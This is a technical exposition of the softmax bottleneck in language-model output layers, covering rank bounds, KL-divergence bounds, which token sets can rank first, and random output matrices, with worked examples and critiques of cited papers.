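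Outsiders can measure the limit on rank in deployed models. Carlini and colleagues sent models many random prompts, stacked the resulting logits into a matrix, and looked for a sharp drop in its singular values. On all but GPT-2 Small of six open models, including one with a width of 8,192, the drop came within one place of the true width. They then reconstructed logits from OpenAI's API and found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of one or two dollars each. OpenAI confirmed these widths and the one they found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would make the rank look higher. These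 experiments confirm that the limit exists in commercial models and that the models use nearly all the dimensions it allows, but they don't show whether a higher limit would improve the predictions.

### From rank to error

Real distributions will almost certainly fail the exact condition. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) note in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* that a narrow softmax layer fails to match almost all probability distributions exactly (the exceptions have measure zero). But tiny irregularities are enough to give a matrix full rank, so this failure may be negligible, and the size of the error is more informative.

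Ganea and colleagues derive a lower bound on it directly from the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. Let A_Q be the matrix of the model's own log-probabilities. Each of its rows is a row of logits minus a constant, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax, so A_Q has rank at most d + 1. By the theorem,

‖A − A_Q‖_F ≥ √(σ_{d+2}(A)² + σ_{d+3}(A)² + …).

This is their Theorem 1, apart from a misprint. In the paper, the left-hand side is squared but the right-hand side still has its square root, in both the theorem and its proof. The printed inequality is true but much too weak if the spectral tail is larger than 1, and it can be false if the tail is smaller than 1.

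For example, suppose there are four tokens and four contexts, and each context gives a different token a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24. With d = 1, the tail of A beyond 2 is about 0.218, so the printed inequality implies that the squared error is at least 0.218. But a layer that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a squared error of only 0.071. The correct lower bound on the squared error is 0.218², or about 0.048.

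### A tighter bound

The bound above allows the model d + 1 dimensions, although it can choose only d of them. Row-centring removes the extra one:

‖A − A_Q‖_F ≥ ‖(A − A_Q)C‖_F = ‖AC − HWᵀC‖_F ≥ √(σ_{d+1}(AC)² + σ_{d+2}(AC)² + …).

The first inequality holds because subtracting the mean from a row of numbers never increases the sum of their squares. The equality holds because C removes the constants that softmax subtracts. The last step applies the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, since HWᵀC has rank at most d. The error is therefore at least the spectral tail beyond d of the row-centred matrix.

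This bound is never weaker than the one from Ganea and colleagues. Adding the row means of A back to the best rank-d approximation of AC gives a matrix of rank at most d + 1 that is as far from A as the approximation is from AC. So the tail of A beyond d + 1 cannot exceed the tail of AC beyond d.

In the example with the distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the old bound is zero at d = 1, because A has only two singular values. The singular values of AC are 0.693 and 0.400, so the new bound is 0.400. Truncating the decomposition of AC gives the logits (0.347, −0.347, 0) for the first context and (−0.347, 0.347, 0) for the second. The probabilities are then about (0.453, 0.227, 0.320) and (0.227, 0.453, 0.320), and the error in log-probability is 0.402.

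The truncated decomposition of AC attains the bound exactly for row-centred logits. The small excess over 0.400 arises because we can't choose the constant that softmax subtracts from each row, so the row's mean log-probability may also be wrong. In each row, this increases the squared error by V times the squared difference between the true mean and the model's.

We can also apply the bound to part of the vocabulary. If we keep only some of the tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, the result is still the output of a softmax layer with the same d. So if the table for 20,000 common tokens, row-centred over those tokens alone, has a large tail of singular values beyond the d-th, the model must make a large error on those tokens, whatever it does with the rest. Restricting the vocabulary is useful because the logarithms of very small probabilities are hard to estimate and can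 dominate the full table.

### A language with one favoured token per context

The bound is easy to calculate for an artificial language with V tokens and V contexts. In context i, token i has probability 1 − ε, and each of the other V − 1 tokens has probability ε/(V − 1). We assume ε is small enough that token i is the most likely.

In every row of A, the favoured token's log-probability exceeds all the others by the same gap,

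g = ln((1 − ε)(V − 1)/ε).

A is therefore a matrix with the same number in every entry, plus g times the identity matrix. Row-centring removes the constant part and leaves AC = gC. The matrix C leaves any vector whose entries add up to zero unchanged, and sends the all-ones vector to zero. It therefore has V − 1 singular values equal to 1, and AC has V − 1 singular values equal to g. An exact match requires d = V − 1, and for a narrower layer

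‖A − A_Q‖_F ≥ g√(V − 1 − d).

In this language, the bound from Ganea and colleagues gives the same figure whenever the all-ones direction has the largest singular value of A, which is true for any small ε.

Equal singular values are the worst case for low-rank approximation. For a layer of Kimi K3's size, with V = 163,840 and d = 7,168, and ε = 0.1, g is about 14.2 and the error is at least 5,622. The norm of AC is 5,749, so even the best layer's error is 98% of the norm.

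The result changes if we weight contexts by unequal frequencies, though the row-centring stays the same. If the frequencies add up to 1, the least weighted squared error is approximately g² times the total frequency of the contexts outside the d most common. If the frequencies also follow Zipf's law, so that the k-th most common context occurs 1/k times as often as the most common, the least squared error falls from 96% of the total to about 25%. So a language can need V − 1 dimensions for an exact match even when a much narrower layer accounts for most of the weighted total.

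We can also calculate the required rank when a context has several favoured tokens. Suppose that in each context the favoured tokens are equally likely and the other tokens share a lower probability. Let Y be the table with a 1 for each favoured token and a 0 for each other token. Each row of AC is then a nonzero multiple of the corresponding row of YC, so the required d is the rank of YC, whatever the probabilities are. Badreddine and colleagues prove that d must be at least rank(Y) − 1. If a million contexts use only 300 different sets of favoured tokens, the rank of YC is at most 300, and a layer with d = 300 can match the probabilities in every context exactly.

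In the original language with one favoured token per context, all the singular values are tied, so many different layers attain the least squared error for row-centred logits, and their predictions can differ widely. With V, d and ε as above and all contexts weighted equally, one such layer gives the favoured token a probability of 0.8998 in 7,169 contexts, close to the correct 0.9, but gives every token the same probability in the other 156,671. Another spreads the error evenly and gives the favoured token a probability of about 1 in 88,000 in every context.

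Neither layer is a good language model, and training would not be expected to produce either, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than squared error in log-probability. A layer with d = 2 could give the favoured token a probability of exactly 0.9 in every context. We can space the tokens' vectors evenly around a circle and point each context's hidden state at its favoured token. Lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1, so some length gives exactly 0.9. This layer's squared error in log-probability would be far larger than that of the other two, because tokens on the opposite side of the circle would have extremely small probabilities.

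## Why a large error in log-probability can cost little cross-entropy

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem limits how small the squared error in log-probability can be, but developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy. A small squared error guarantees a small KL divergence, but the KL divergence can also be small when the squared error is large. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a narrow output layer raises the training loss.

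### Errors on rare tokens

Ganea and colleagues raise this objection to their own bound. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the same error in probability changes the logarithm much more for a rare token than for a common one. Adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.5 raises its logarithm by 0.002, while adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.001 raises its logarithm by 0.69. Squared error in log-probability therefore gives most weight to the tail of each distribution, which is long in natural language.

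Suppose a token has a true probability of 10⁻⁸ and the model gives it 10⁻¹². To find how much this error adds to the cross-entropy, we can write the KL divergence as a sum over tokens of p ln(p/q) − p + q, where p is the true probability and q is the model's. The last two terms cancel in the sum because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, but including them keeps each token's share from being negative. The table compares the rare token with a common one whose probability the model halves.

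| True probability | Model's probability | Squared error in log-probability | Share of KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 84.8 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.097 |

The error on the rare token adds 177 times as much to the squared error, but the error on the common token adds over a million times as much to the KL divergence. A model could make the rare-token error on 100,000 tokens in the same context, which would add about 8.5 million to the squared error but only 0.008 nats to the KL divergence.

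### A small tail guarantees a small loss

Let F(z) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)), a function called log-sum-exp. Its gradient is the softmax of z. If a is a row of logits that gives the true probabilities p, and z is the model's row, then ln pᵢ = aᵢ − F(a) and ln qᵢ = zᵢ − F(z). Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = F(z) − F(a) − Σ pᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ).

The right-hand side is the height of F at z above its tangent plane at a. For a convex function, this gap is called a Bregman divergence, and its size depends on how sharply the function curves.

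Let Δ be the row-centred difference z − a. On the straight line from a to z, the second derivative of F at the point a + sΔ is the variance of the entries of Δ under the softmax probabilities at that point, written Var_s(Δ). By Taylor's theorem,

KL(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) Var_s(Δ) ds.

The variance of numbers that lie between m and M is at most (M − m)²/4. Since (M − m)² ≤ 2(M² + m²) ≤ 2‖Δ‖², the variance is at most ½‖Δ‖². The factor (1 − s) integrates to ½, so

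KL(p‖q) ≤ ¼‖Δ‖².

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the variance step, a standard way to prove that softmax never changes by more than half as much as its logits. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the same constant for every ℓp norm. The factor of ¼ cannot be improved, because two tokens with probability ½ each come arbitrarily close to it as the errors shrink. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) also uses the Bregman form, but with a constant of ½.

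Now let the model's logits be the truncated decomposition of AC, the row-centred log-probability matrix. Averaging over the N contexts gives

average KL ≤ (σ_{d+1}(AC)² + σ_{d+2}(AC)² + …)/(4N).

So if the spectral tail is small, some layer of width d has a small loss. In the earlier example with the distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the squared tail at d = 1 is 0.16 and the bound is 0.020 nats per context. The truncated decomposition increases cross-entropy by 0.012 nats per context.

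The quadratic bound is loose for large errors. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) adds a second bound, KL ≤ √2‖Δ‖, which is lower once ‖Δ‖ exceeds about 5.7. The paper is about attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, but attention also uses a softmax, and the inequality holds for any softmax. In the language with one favoured token per context, at the size of Kimi K3's output layer and with ε = 0.1, the quadratic bound is 48 nats per context and the linear bound is about 20. Neither is useful there, because giving every token the same probability gives a KL of only 10.5 nats.

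### A lower bound needs a floor on the probabilities

The same integral gives a lower bound if no probability is too small. Suppose that all true and model probabilities are at least δ. Then so are all the probabilities on the line between them: at the point s they are proportional to pᵢ¹⁻ˢqᵢˢ, which is at least δ, and these products add up to at most 1. The variance is then at least δ‖Δ‖², so

KL(p‖q) ≥ (δ/2)‖Δ‖².

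By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, any layer of width d that respects the floor has an average KL divergence of at least δ/(2N) times the squared spectral tail.

This lower bound on the loss is weak. V probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all exceed 1/V, so δ is at most 1/V. The constants in the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of at least V/2, or about 82,000 for Kimi K3's vocabulary. If the least likely token has probability 10⁻¹², the factor is 500 billion.

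In *The Quantum Shortcut*, Nebli, Keibel and colleagues (2026) claim a stronger result. Their Proposition 6.1 (also called Theorem 6.1) has nearly the same formula, but with p_min in place of δ and a tail that starts one place later because their layer has a bias. They state that the result holds for every setting of the model's parameters, and conclude that no optimiser or training schedule can take a narrow layer below this margin.

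The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nebli and colleagues define p_min as a floor on the probabilities between the true logits and the model's own, so it depends on the model and can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proposition therefore gives no single positive margin that holds for all models. They describe the floor as an assumption about the region that training passes through. As they acknowledge, their experiments don't test the margin either, because their models predict bytes. V is therefore only 256, which is smaller than d (1,024), so the margin is zero.

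Conangla Planes proves a bound that does hold for every model. It needs a floor a only on the true probabilities:

KL(p‖q) ≥ (a/2e²) × min(‖Δ‖², ‖Δ‖).

Without the assumption about the model, the bound grows only linearly once the error is large. The sum of the bound over contexts is smallest when a single context has all the error. So if T is the spectral tail of AC beyond d, the total KL divergence over all N contexts is at least (a/2e²) × min(T², T).

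In the favoured-token language at Kimi K3's size, p_min can be at most the smallest true probability, about 6 × 10⁻⁷. At that value, Nebli and colleagues' lower bound on the increase in cross-entropy would be 0.00006 nats per context. The lower bound that holds for every model is 0.0000000014 nats. Too low a rank therefore always increases cross-entropy when the true probabilities are positive and the number of contexts is finite, but the guaranteed increase can be negligible.

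A floor on probability is easier to justify for common tokens. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is at least the total true probability of any set of tokens times the KL divergence within that set. Conangla Planes uses this to prove a lower bound that ignores the rare tokens. If 100 tokens had 90% of the probability in every context, and each had at least 0.1% of the set's total, the constant a/2e² would become about 0.00006, however rare the other tokens were. But different tokens are likely after "north" than after "import", so a set small enough to have a high floor will usually hold most of the probability in only some contexts.

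### A growing tail and a vanishing loss

Without a floor, no lower bound on the excess cross-entropy can be stated in terms of the spectral tail. The favoured-token language, in which each context's favoured token has probability 1 − ε, is a counterexample with d = 2.

Take the layer described earlier, with the token vectors spaced evenly around a circle and each hidden state pointing at its favoured token. Let the circle have radius 1 and the hidden state have length α. A token at an angle θ from the favoured one then has the logit α cos θ, so its logit is lower than the favoured token's by α(1 − cos θ). The values of 1 − cos θ add up to V around the circle, and the smallest one other than zero is γ = 1 − cos(2π/V). The cross-entropy is therefore

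αεV/(V − 1) + ln(1 + Σ exp(−α(1 − cos θⱼ))) ≤ αεV/(V − 1) + (V − 1)exp(−αγ),

where the sum is over the tokens that are not favoured. Now set α = ln(1/ε)/γ. The right-hand side becomes

ε ln(1/ε) × V/((V − 1)γ) + (V − 1)ε.

With V fixed, both terms go to zero as ε goes to zero. The KL divergence is never more than the cross-entropy, so it goes to zero too. But the least Frobenius error, g√(V − 3) at d = 2, grows without limit, because g, the gap between the favoured token's log-probability and the others', grows without limit. The table gives figures for six tokens, with α chosen to minimise the KL divergence.

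| ε | Least Frobenius error at d = 2 | KL divergence per context on the circle (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.058 |
| 0.0001 | 18.7 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 26.7 | 0.000019 |

So even for fixed V, N and d, a larger tail does not guarantee any particular loss. This is consistent with the lower bounds above, because the smallest true probability, ε/(V − 1), also goes to zero. The loss is small in absolute terms but not relative to the entropy, which goes to zero at about the same rate. At ε = 0.000001, the KL divergence is 14% larger than the entropy. The layer therefore predicts the exceptions badly, but they are too rare to affect the average much.

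Conangla Planes studies a related effect in attention, where the softmax is over a fixed set of vectors that the model update cannot change. The reduction in rank can be much smaller there. In one family of examples, matching the finite logits requires rank k, while approaching the limiting probabilities requires rank k − ⌊k/3⌋, which is lower by at most a third.

### What the top-token result covers

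Godey and Artzi use the circle to prove Proposition A.4, their result on the most likely token. That token's true probability is between 1/V and 1, so lengthening the hidden state can bring the model's probability for it as close to the true value as we like. The model also gives this token the highest probability, because the token's vector points in the same direction as the hidden state. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the model's most likely token, is therefore correct in every context. The same construction works when d is more than 2, because the layer can ignore the extra dimensions.

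The proposition does not cover the other tokens, whose probabilities depend on their positions on the circle. Suppose that one of six tokens has a true probability of 0.5 and the others have 0.1 each. The hidden state that gives the top token exactly 0.5 gives its two neighbours 0.207 each and the token opposite only 0.015. The KL divergence is 0.25 nats, hardly better than the 0.29 from giving all six tokens the same probability. The lowest divergence possible with these token vectors is 0.13, so to minimise cross-entropy the model must lower the top token's probability to 0.33. Distributions with several likely tokens are even harder to match.

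The circle is also impractical for a large vocabulary. With 163,840 tokens, neighbouring vectors are so close that a hidden state needs a length of about four billion to give the favoured token a probability of 0.9.

Many more vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another in thousands of dimensions. Suppose the token vectors are random unit vectors in 7,168 dimensions. Any two are nearly perpendicular, with a typical inner product of about 0.012. For ε = 0.1, a hidden state of length 14.2 in the direction of the favoured token gives that token a probability of 0.9. The other tokens' logits are all close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so they share the remaining probability almost equally, as they should. The table compares this layer with two others for the same language.

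| Layer with V = 163,840 and d = 7,168 | Frobenius error in row-centred logits | KL divergence per context (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every token | 5,749 | 10.5 |
| Best rank-d approximation, with the error spread evenly | 5,622 | 9.9 |
| Random token vectors | about 27,500 | about 0.0014 |

Of the three layers, the one with random token vectors has by far the largest squared error, which is the quantity that truncation minimises. But it is a nearly perfect language model, with a loss about 7,000 times smaller than that of the best rank-d approximation. This example doesn't depend on ε going to zero, on a layer with only two dimensions, or on enormous hidden states.

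### Applying the theorem to the output matrix

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) try to connect the theorem to the loss through the output matrix instead of the table of log-probabilities. They imagine an ideal output matrix W\* that works with perfect hidden states of unlimited dimension, and ask how much the loss rises if the matrix can have rank at most d.

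The proof of their Theorem 5.3 has two steps. First, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, some matrix of rank d lies at a distance from W\* equal to the spectral tail of W\* beyond d. Second, a small change to W\* changes the loss by at most a constant times the size of that change. So as d approaches V, the rise in loss is at most proportional to the tail.

This is an upper bound on the loss. It shows that a narrow layer does little harm when the tail is small, but it cannot prove that low rank limits performance, because it would hold even if every narrow layer were perfect. Godey and colleagues write that their bound "can be rather loose in practice", since they know of no reason why the closest matrix to W\* should have the lowest loss.

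The upper bound can be tightened because W\* minimises the loss, so a small change to W\* has no first-order effect. The curvature is at most one quarter, so the loss rises by at most a constant times the square of the tail.

The singular values of an output matrix W also depend on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling one coordinate of every hidden state and halving the matching column of W changes the singular values but leaves all predictions the same. Conangla Planes makes a similar point about weight updates in attention, where a direction with a large singular value has no effect if the inputs never use it, and so weights each direction by how much the inputs use it before computing the tail.

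Godey and colleagues also compared the tail with the loss in Pythia-1B, an open language model built for research. They froze the rest of the network, trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens, and plotted the final loss against the relative tail of the original output matrix at the same rank. The loss rose slowly as the tail grew, and performance began to suffer only when the tail exceeded about 60% of the matrix's norm. Any matrix of that rank would be a poor copy of the original, but an output layer trained for cross-entropy at that rank still predicted about as well.

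### The exact least loss for a given output matrix

Theorem 2 of Ganea and colleagues gives the lowest cross-entropy that any hidden state can achieve, for a fixed output matrix W and a context with true distribution p. Let E_p[w] be the average of the token vectors, weighted by p. The minimum cross-entropy equals the highest entropy among all distributions R over the vocabulary with the same average, E_R[w] = E_p[w]. Since the average has d coordinates, R must satisfy d linear constraints.

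The proof starts from the cross-entropy for a hidden state h, which is

ln(Σ exp(h·wᵢ)) − h·E_p[w].

The cross-entropy of p against the model depends on p only through the average E_p[w], so every distribution R with the same average has the same cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, so the model's loss is at least the entropy of every such R. At the best hidden state h, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is zero, so the model's own distribution q satisfies E_q[w] = E_p[w]. Therefore q is one of the distributions R, and its entropy equals the loss.

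In the toy model for "The cat slept on the", the average token vector is (1.25, 0.875), and the distributions over "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "bed" with this average are

(0.5 + 2t, 0.25 − 3t, 0.125, 0.125 + t)

for every t that leaves no entry negative, with t = 0 for the true probabilities. The entropy is highest at t ≈ −0.014, where the probabilities are 0.472, 0.292, 0.125 and 0.111. These are the best predictions found for this W earlier. Their entropy is 1.218 nats and that of the true distribution is 1.213. The difference is the KL divergence of 0.005.

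Adding a column to W adds a constraint, so the lowest achievable cross-entropy can only fall or stay the same. How far it falls depends on whether the new constraint rules out the high-entropy alternatives to p, which the singular values of A don't determine.

The constraints also help to identify a trained model's mistakes. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) uses W to find tokens whose probabilities may be wrong because of the softmax bottleneck, regardless of how those probabilities rank. In the toy model, if we know only W and the best predictions, the true probability of "sofa" could be anything from 0 to 0.625, although the model gives it 0.292. The model gives "roof" 0.125, and this is the only probability that must be correct. A rule that discards all tokens below some probability could not remove "sofa" without also removing "roof".

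### Fitting the whole table by cross-entropy

Theorem 2 takes W as given, but a language model's W must be learned, and the same W is used for all contexts. Finding the H and W with the lowest total cross-entropy is a case of exponential-family principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the low-rank table closest to the data in squared error, and the singular value decomposition gives this table. The exponential-family version treats the entries of a low-rank table as the parameters of probability distributions and maximises the likelihood of the data. For a softmax layer, those parameters are the logits.

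This problem has no equivalent of truncation. It is convex in H when W is fixed, and in W when H is fixed, but not in both together. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit errors under the true probabilities, so the problem is close to a weighted low-rank approximation in which each token's weight differs between contexts. Conangla Planes shows that if the largest and smallest logit errors in a context differ by at most 1, the KL divergence is between 0.37 and 0.72 times the variance, however rare some of the tokens are.

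A numerical fit can still show what a given rank allows. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted H and W directly to these distributions by minimising cross-entropy, with d = 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The resulting H and W matched the distributions far more closely than any fully trained Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. For these contexts, the rank limit therefore explains little of the trained models' error.

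The fit had some advantages over a real model. Its hidden states were free parameters, whereas a real model must compute them from the text. It also had to match only 84,000 contexts, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions in training. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more contexts. Half of the distributions had an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, so in many contexts one token had nearly all the probability. A narrow layer can predict such contexts well even when the log-probability matrix has a large spectral tail, as the favoured-token language shows.

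## Which sets of likely tokens a narrow layer can and cannot produce

An output layer with two dimensions can make any single token the most likely if its token vectors lie on a circle. But many contexts have several plausible next tokens, and the layer then has to rank all of them above the rest of the vocabulary.

### Separating the likely tokens from the rest

The layer can make every token in a set S more likely than every other token only if there is a hidden state h and a number c such that the logit h·wᵢ is above c for every token in S and below c for every other token. In two dimensions, this means that a straight line separates the vectors of S from all the other vectors. In d dimensions, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions separates them.

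Such a surface exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. The convex hull of a group of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. If some weighted average of the vectors in S equals a weighted average of the others, then the corresponding averages of their logits are equal for every h, so the tokens in S cannot all have higher logits than the rest. If the hulls do not meet, the surface exists by the separating hyperplane theorem.

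The order of the tokens depends only on the direction of h. Its length affects how much more likely the top tokens are.

In the toy model, the vectors are (2, 1) for "mat", (1, 1) for "sofa", (1, 0) for "roof" and (−1, 1) for "bed". Four of the six pairs of tokens can be the top two. The exceptions are "mat" with "bed" and "sofa" with "roof", because the vector for "sofa" lies on the line between those for "mat" and "bed".

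### Tokens that can never come first

If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so its logit can never be higher than all of theirs. In the toy model, no hidden state makes "sofa" the single most likely token. The highest probability "sofa" can approach is 0.346, and the probability of "mat" is then 0.436.

The limit is stricter when a token's vector is the plain average of k others. The token's probability, q, is the geometric mean of their probabilities, which is at most their ordinary mean. Those k probabilities add up to at most 1 − q, so q ≤ (1 − q)/k, which gives q ≤ 1/(k + 1). For example, a token whose vector is the average of nine others cannot have a probability above 10%.

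Demeter, Kimmel and Downey describe this effect in *Stolen Probability* (2020) as some words "stealing" probability from others because of where their vectors lie. They find that it changes perplexity little overall but causes significant errors in certain cases.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 machine translation models for tokens that can never come first. Token i can come first exactly when some h satisfies h·(wᵢ − wⱼ) > 0 for every other token j. These conditions are linear in h, so a linear program can check them. They found tokens that can never come first in 13 of the translation models and in none of the language models. The affected tokens were all noisy and infrequent, and the researchers conclude that most practitioners need not worry about them.

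These two papers are compatible, since one describes the effect and the other measures how often it occurs. Godey and Artzi's result is also compatible with both, because it shows that every token can be the most likely one under some output matrix, not under every trained matrix.

When token vectors have thousands of dimensions, a layer is unlikely to have tokens that can never rank first. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so any of them can rank first. For a token never to rank first, its vector must be much closer to the centre of the others than a random vector would be.

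### King, woman, queen and man

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, argue that the bottleneck also affects likely words. Word vectors often reflect analogies, so that the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". If the two differences are exactly equal, then

king + woman = queen + man,

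and the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. For every hidden state, the logits of "king" and "woman" then have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", so "king" and "woman" cannot both outrank the other two. In terms of probabilities,

q(king) × q(woman) = q(queen) × q(man).

Chang and McCallum use the example of a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow to the king or the woman first. The sentence stops at "decided on the", and they give 0.4 as the ideal probability for both "woman" and "king" as the next word. GPT-2 gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1, although the sentence mentions neither a queen nor a man. If the parallelogram were exact, "king" would have a probability of only 0.2 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.04.

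A simplified case shows how large an error the rule can cause. Suppose "king" and "woman" each have probability 0.45, and "queen" and "man" each have 0.05. By the theorem of Ganea and colleagues on the exact least loss, the best prediction has the same average token vector as the true distribution, so we can only move equal amounts of probability from "king" and "woman" to "queen" and "man". The rule holds only when all four reach 0.25, where the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. This error matters more than the errors on very rare tokens, because half of the model's predictions in this context would be "queen" or "man" instead of a tenth.

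In a real model, the parallelogram is only approximate. Let δ = king + woman − queen − man. To give "king" and "woman" probability 0.4 each and "queen" and "man" 0.01 each, the hidden state h must satisfy h·δ = ln(0.4²/0.01²) ≈ 7.4. If δ is not zero, a long enough h in the right direction satisfies this equation, but h must also keep every other token's logit low. Normalisation limits the length of h, so the distribution can still be unreachable if δ is small enough.

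Chang and McCallum say that a single hidden state cannot produce all distributions "regardless of the LM size or training data size". This is true when d < V − 1, but it doesn't mean that every model must fail on this sentence. With three or more dimensions, four vectors need not lie in one plane, so training determines whether they form a parallelogram. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives some reason to expect that they nearly do, noting that similar words have similar output vectors after pretraining and that each word has the same vector in every context.

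The jester example alone also cannot show that the output layer caused the error, because GPT-2 may have computed a poor hidden state for the sentence. Changing the output layer gives better evidence. Chang and McCallum report that their multi-facet softmax, a variant of the mixture of softmaxes, achieved "two-fold improvements" in perplexity over the ordinary mixture on GPT-2 and BERT. This presumably means that it improved on a single softmax by twice as much as the ordinary mixture did, not that it halved the perplexity.

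### The most any output matrix can do

The largest m for which some output matrix lets every set of m tokens outrank the rest is d/2, rounded down. The proof constructs a matrix that achieves this and then shows that no matrix can do better.

The matrix uses the moment curve, the curve of points (t, t², …, t^d). Give each token a different number tᵢ and let its vector be the point at tᵢ. Its logit is then

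h₁tᵢ + h₂tᵢ² + … + h_d tᵢ^d,

a polynomial in tᵢ whose coefficients are the entries of the hidden state. The polynomial has no constant term, but softmax ignores constants, so the network can in effect choose any polynomial of degree up to d.

For a set S of m tokens, the polynomial −∏(t − tᵢ)², with the product taken over the tokens in S, has degree 2m. It is zero at every token in S and negative everywhere else, so the tokens in S outrank all others whenever d ≥ 2m.

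For example, take six tokens with t = 1, 2, …, 6 and d = 4, and let the second and fifth be the likely ones. The polynomial is

−(t − 2)²(t − 5)² = −t⁴ + 14t³ − 69t² + 140t − 100,

so the hidden state is (140, −69, 14, −1).

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, less 100 | −16 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −16 |
| Probability | 0.00000006 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.00000006 |

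The likely tokens need not be equally likely. Some polynomial Q of degree at most m − 1 equals the logarithm of the true probability at each token in S. If the logits are Q(t) minus α times the product of squares, raising α lowers the logits of all tokens outside S and leaves those in S unchanged. For some α, the tokens outside S have exactly their true total probability. So with d ≥ 2m, one fixed W can give any m tokens exactly their true probabilities in every context, as long as the other tokens' total probability is not zero.

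The other half of the proof generalises the parallelogram. Take any d + 2 tokens and look for numbers aᵢ, not all zero, such that

Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢ = 0.

These are d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. The tokens with positive aᵢ form one group and those with negative aᵢ form another. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling shows that a weighted average of the first group's vectors equals a weighted average of the second's, which is Radon's theorem. Neither group can then outrank the other. The smaller group has at most half of the d + 2 tokens, so every output matrix with V ≥ d + 2 has some set of at most d/2 + 1 tokens that can never outrank the rest.

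If the token vectors in a layer of Kimi K3's size lie on the moment curve, the layer can make any set of up to 3,584 tokens the most likely ones. No W can do this for every set of up to 3,585 tokens. In two dimensions the limit is one token, which placing the vectors on a circle achieves.

The moment curve is useless in practice. If the tᵢ are whole numbers up to 163,840, the vectors contain entries as large as about 7 × 10²⁰ even for m = 2. The logits then depend on small differences between very large numbers, and common 16-bit formats keep only about three significant digits, too few to preserve these differences.

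### Random output matrices

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove bounds showing that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens for "rather large values of m". Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify.

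A rough calculation shows why random vectors work. Suppose the entries of W are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d, so that each token vector has a length of about 1. To give m chosen tokens the same logit g, take the shortest hidden state that does so, the kind of hidden state that Basri and Jacobs analyse. Its squared length is about g²md/(d − m). The other tokens' vectors are independent of this hidden state, so their logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about g√(m/(d − m)). The largest of V such numbers is at most about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. The chosen tokens therefore outrank the rest if

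m < d/(1 + 2 ln V).

This is a condition for a typical set of m tokens, whereas the limit of d/2 is for every set. The table gives both.

| Model size | d | Typical set, random matrix | Every set, best possible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | about 25 | 320 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | about 34 | 384 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | about 99 | 1,280 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | about 287 | 3,584 |

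The figures for random matrices are conservative, because the shortest hidden state is not always the best one.

Suppose m tokens share 90% of the probability equally and the remaining tokens share the other 10% equally. With random token vectors, a layer of Kimi K3's size can also give the m tokens exactly the right probabilities, but with the following drawback.

| Favoured tokens | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence if all tokens are equally likely (nats) | Typical error factor for each other token |
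|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

All of the remaining error is in how the layer divides the last 10% among the unlikely tokens.

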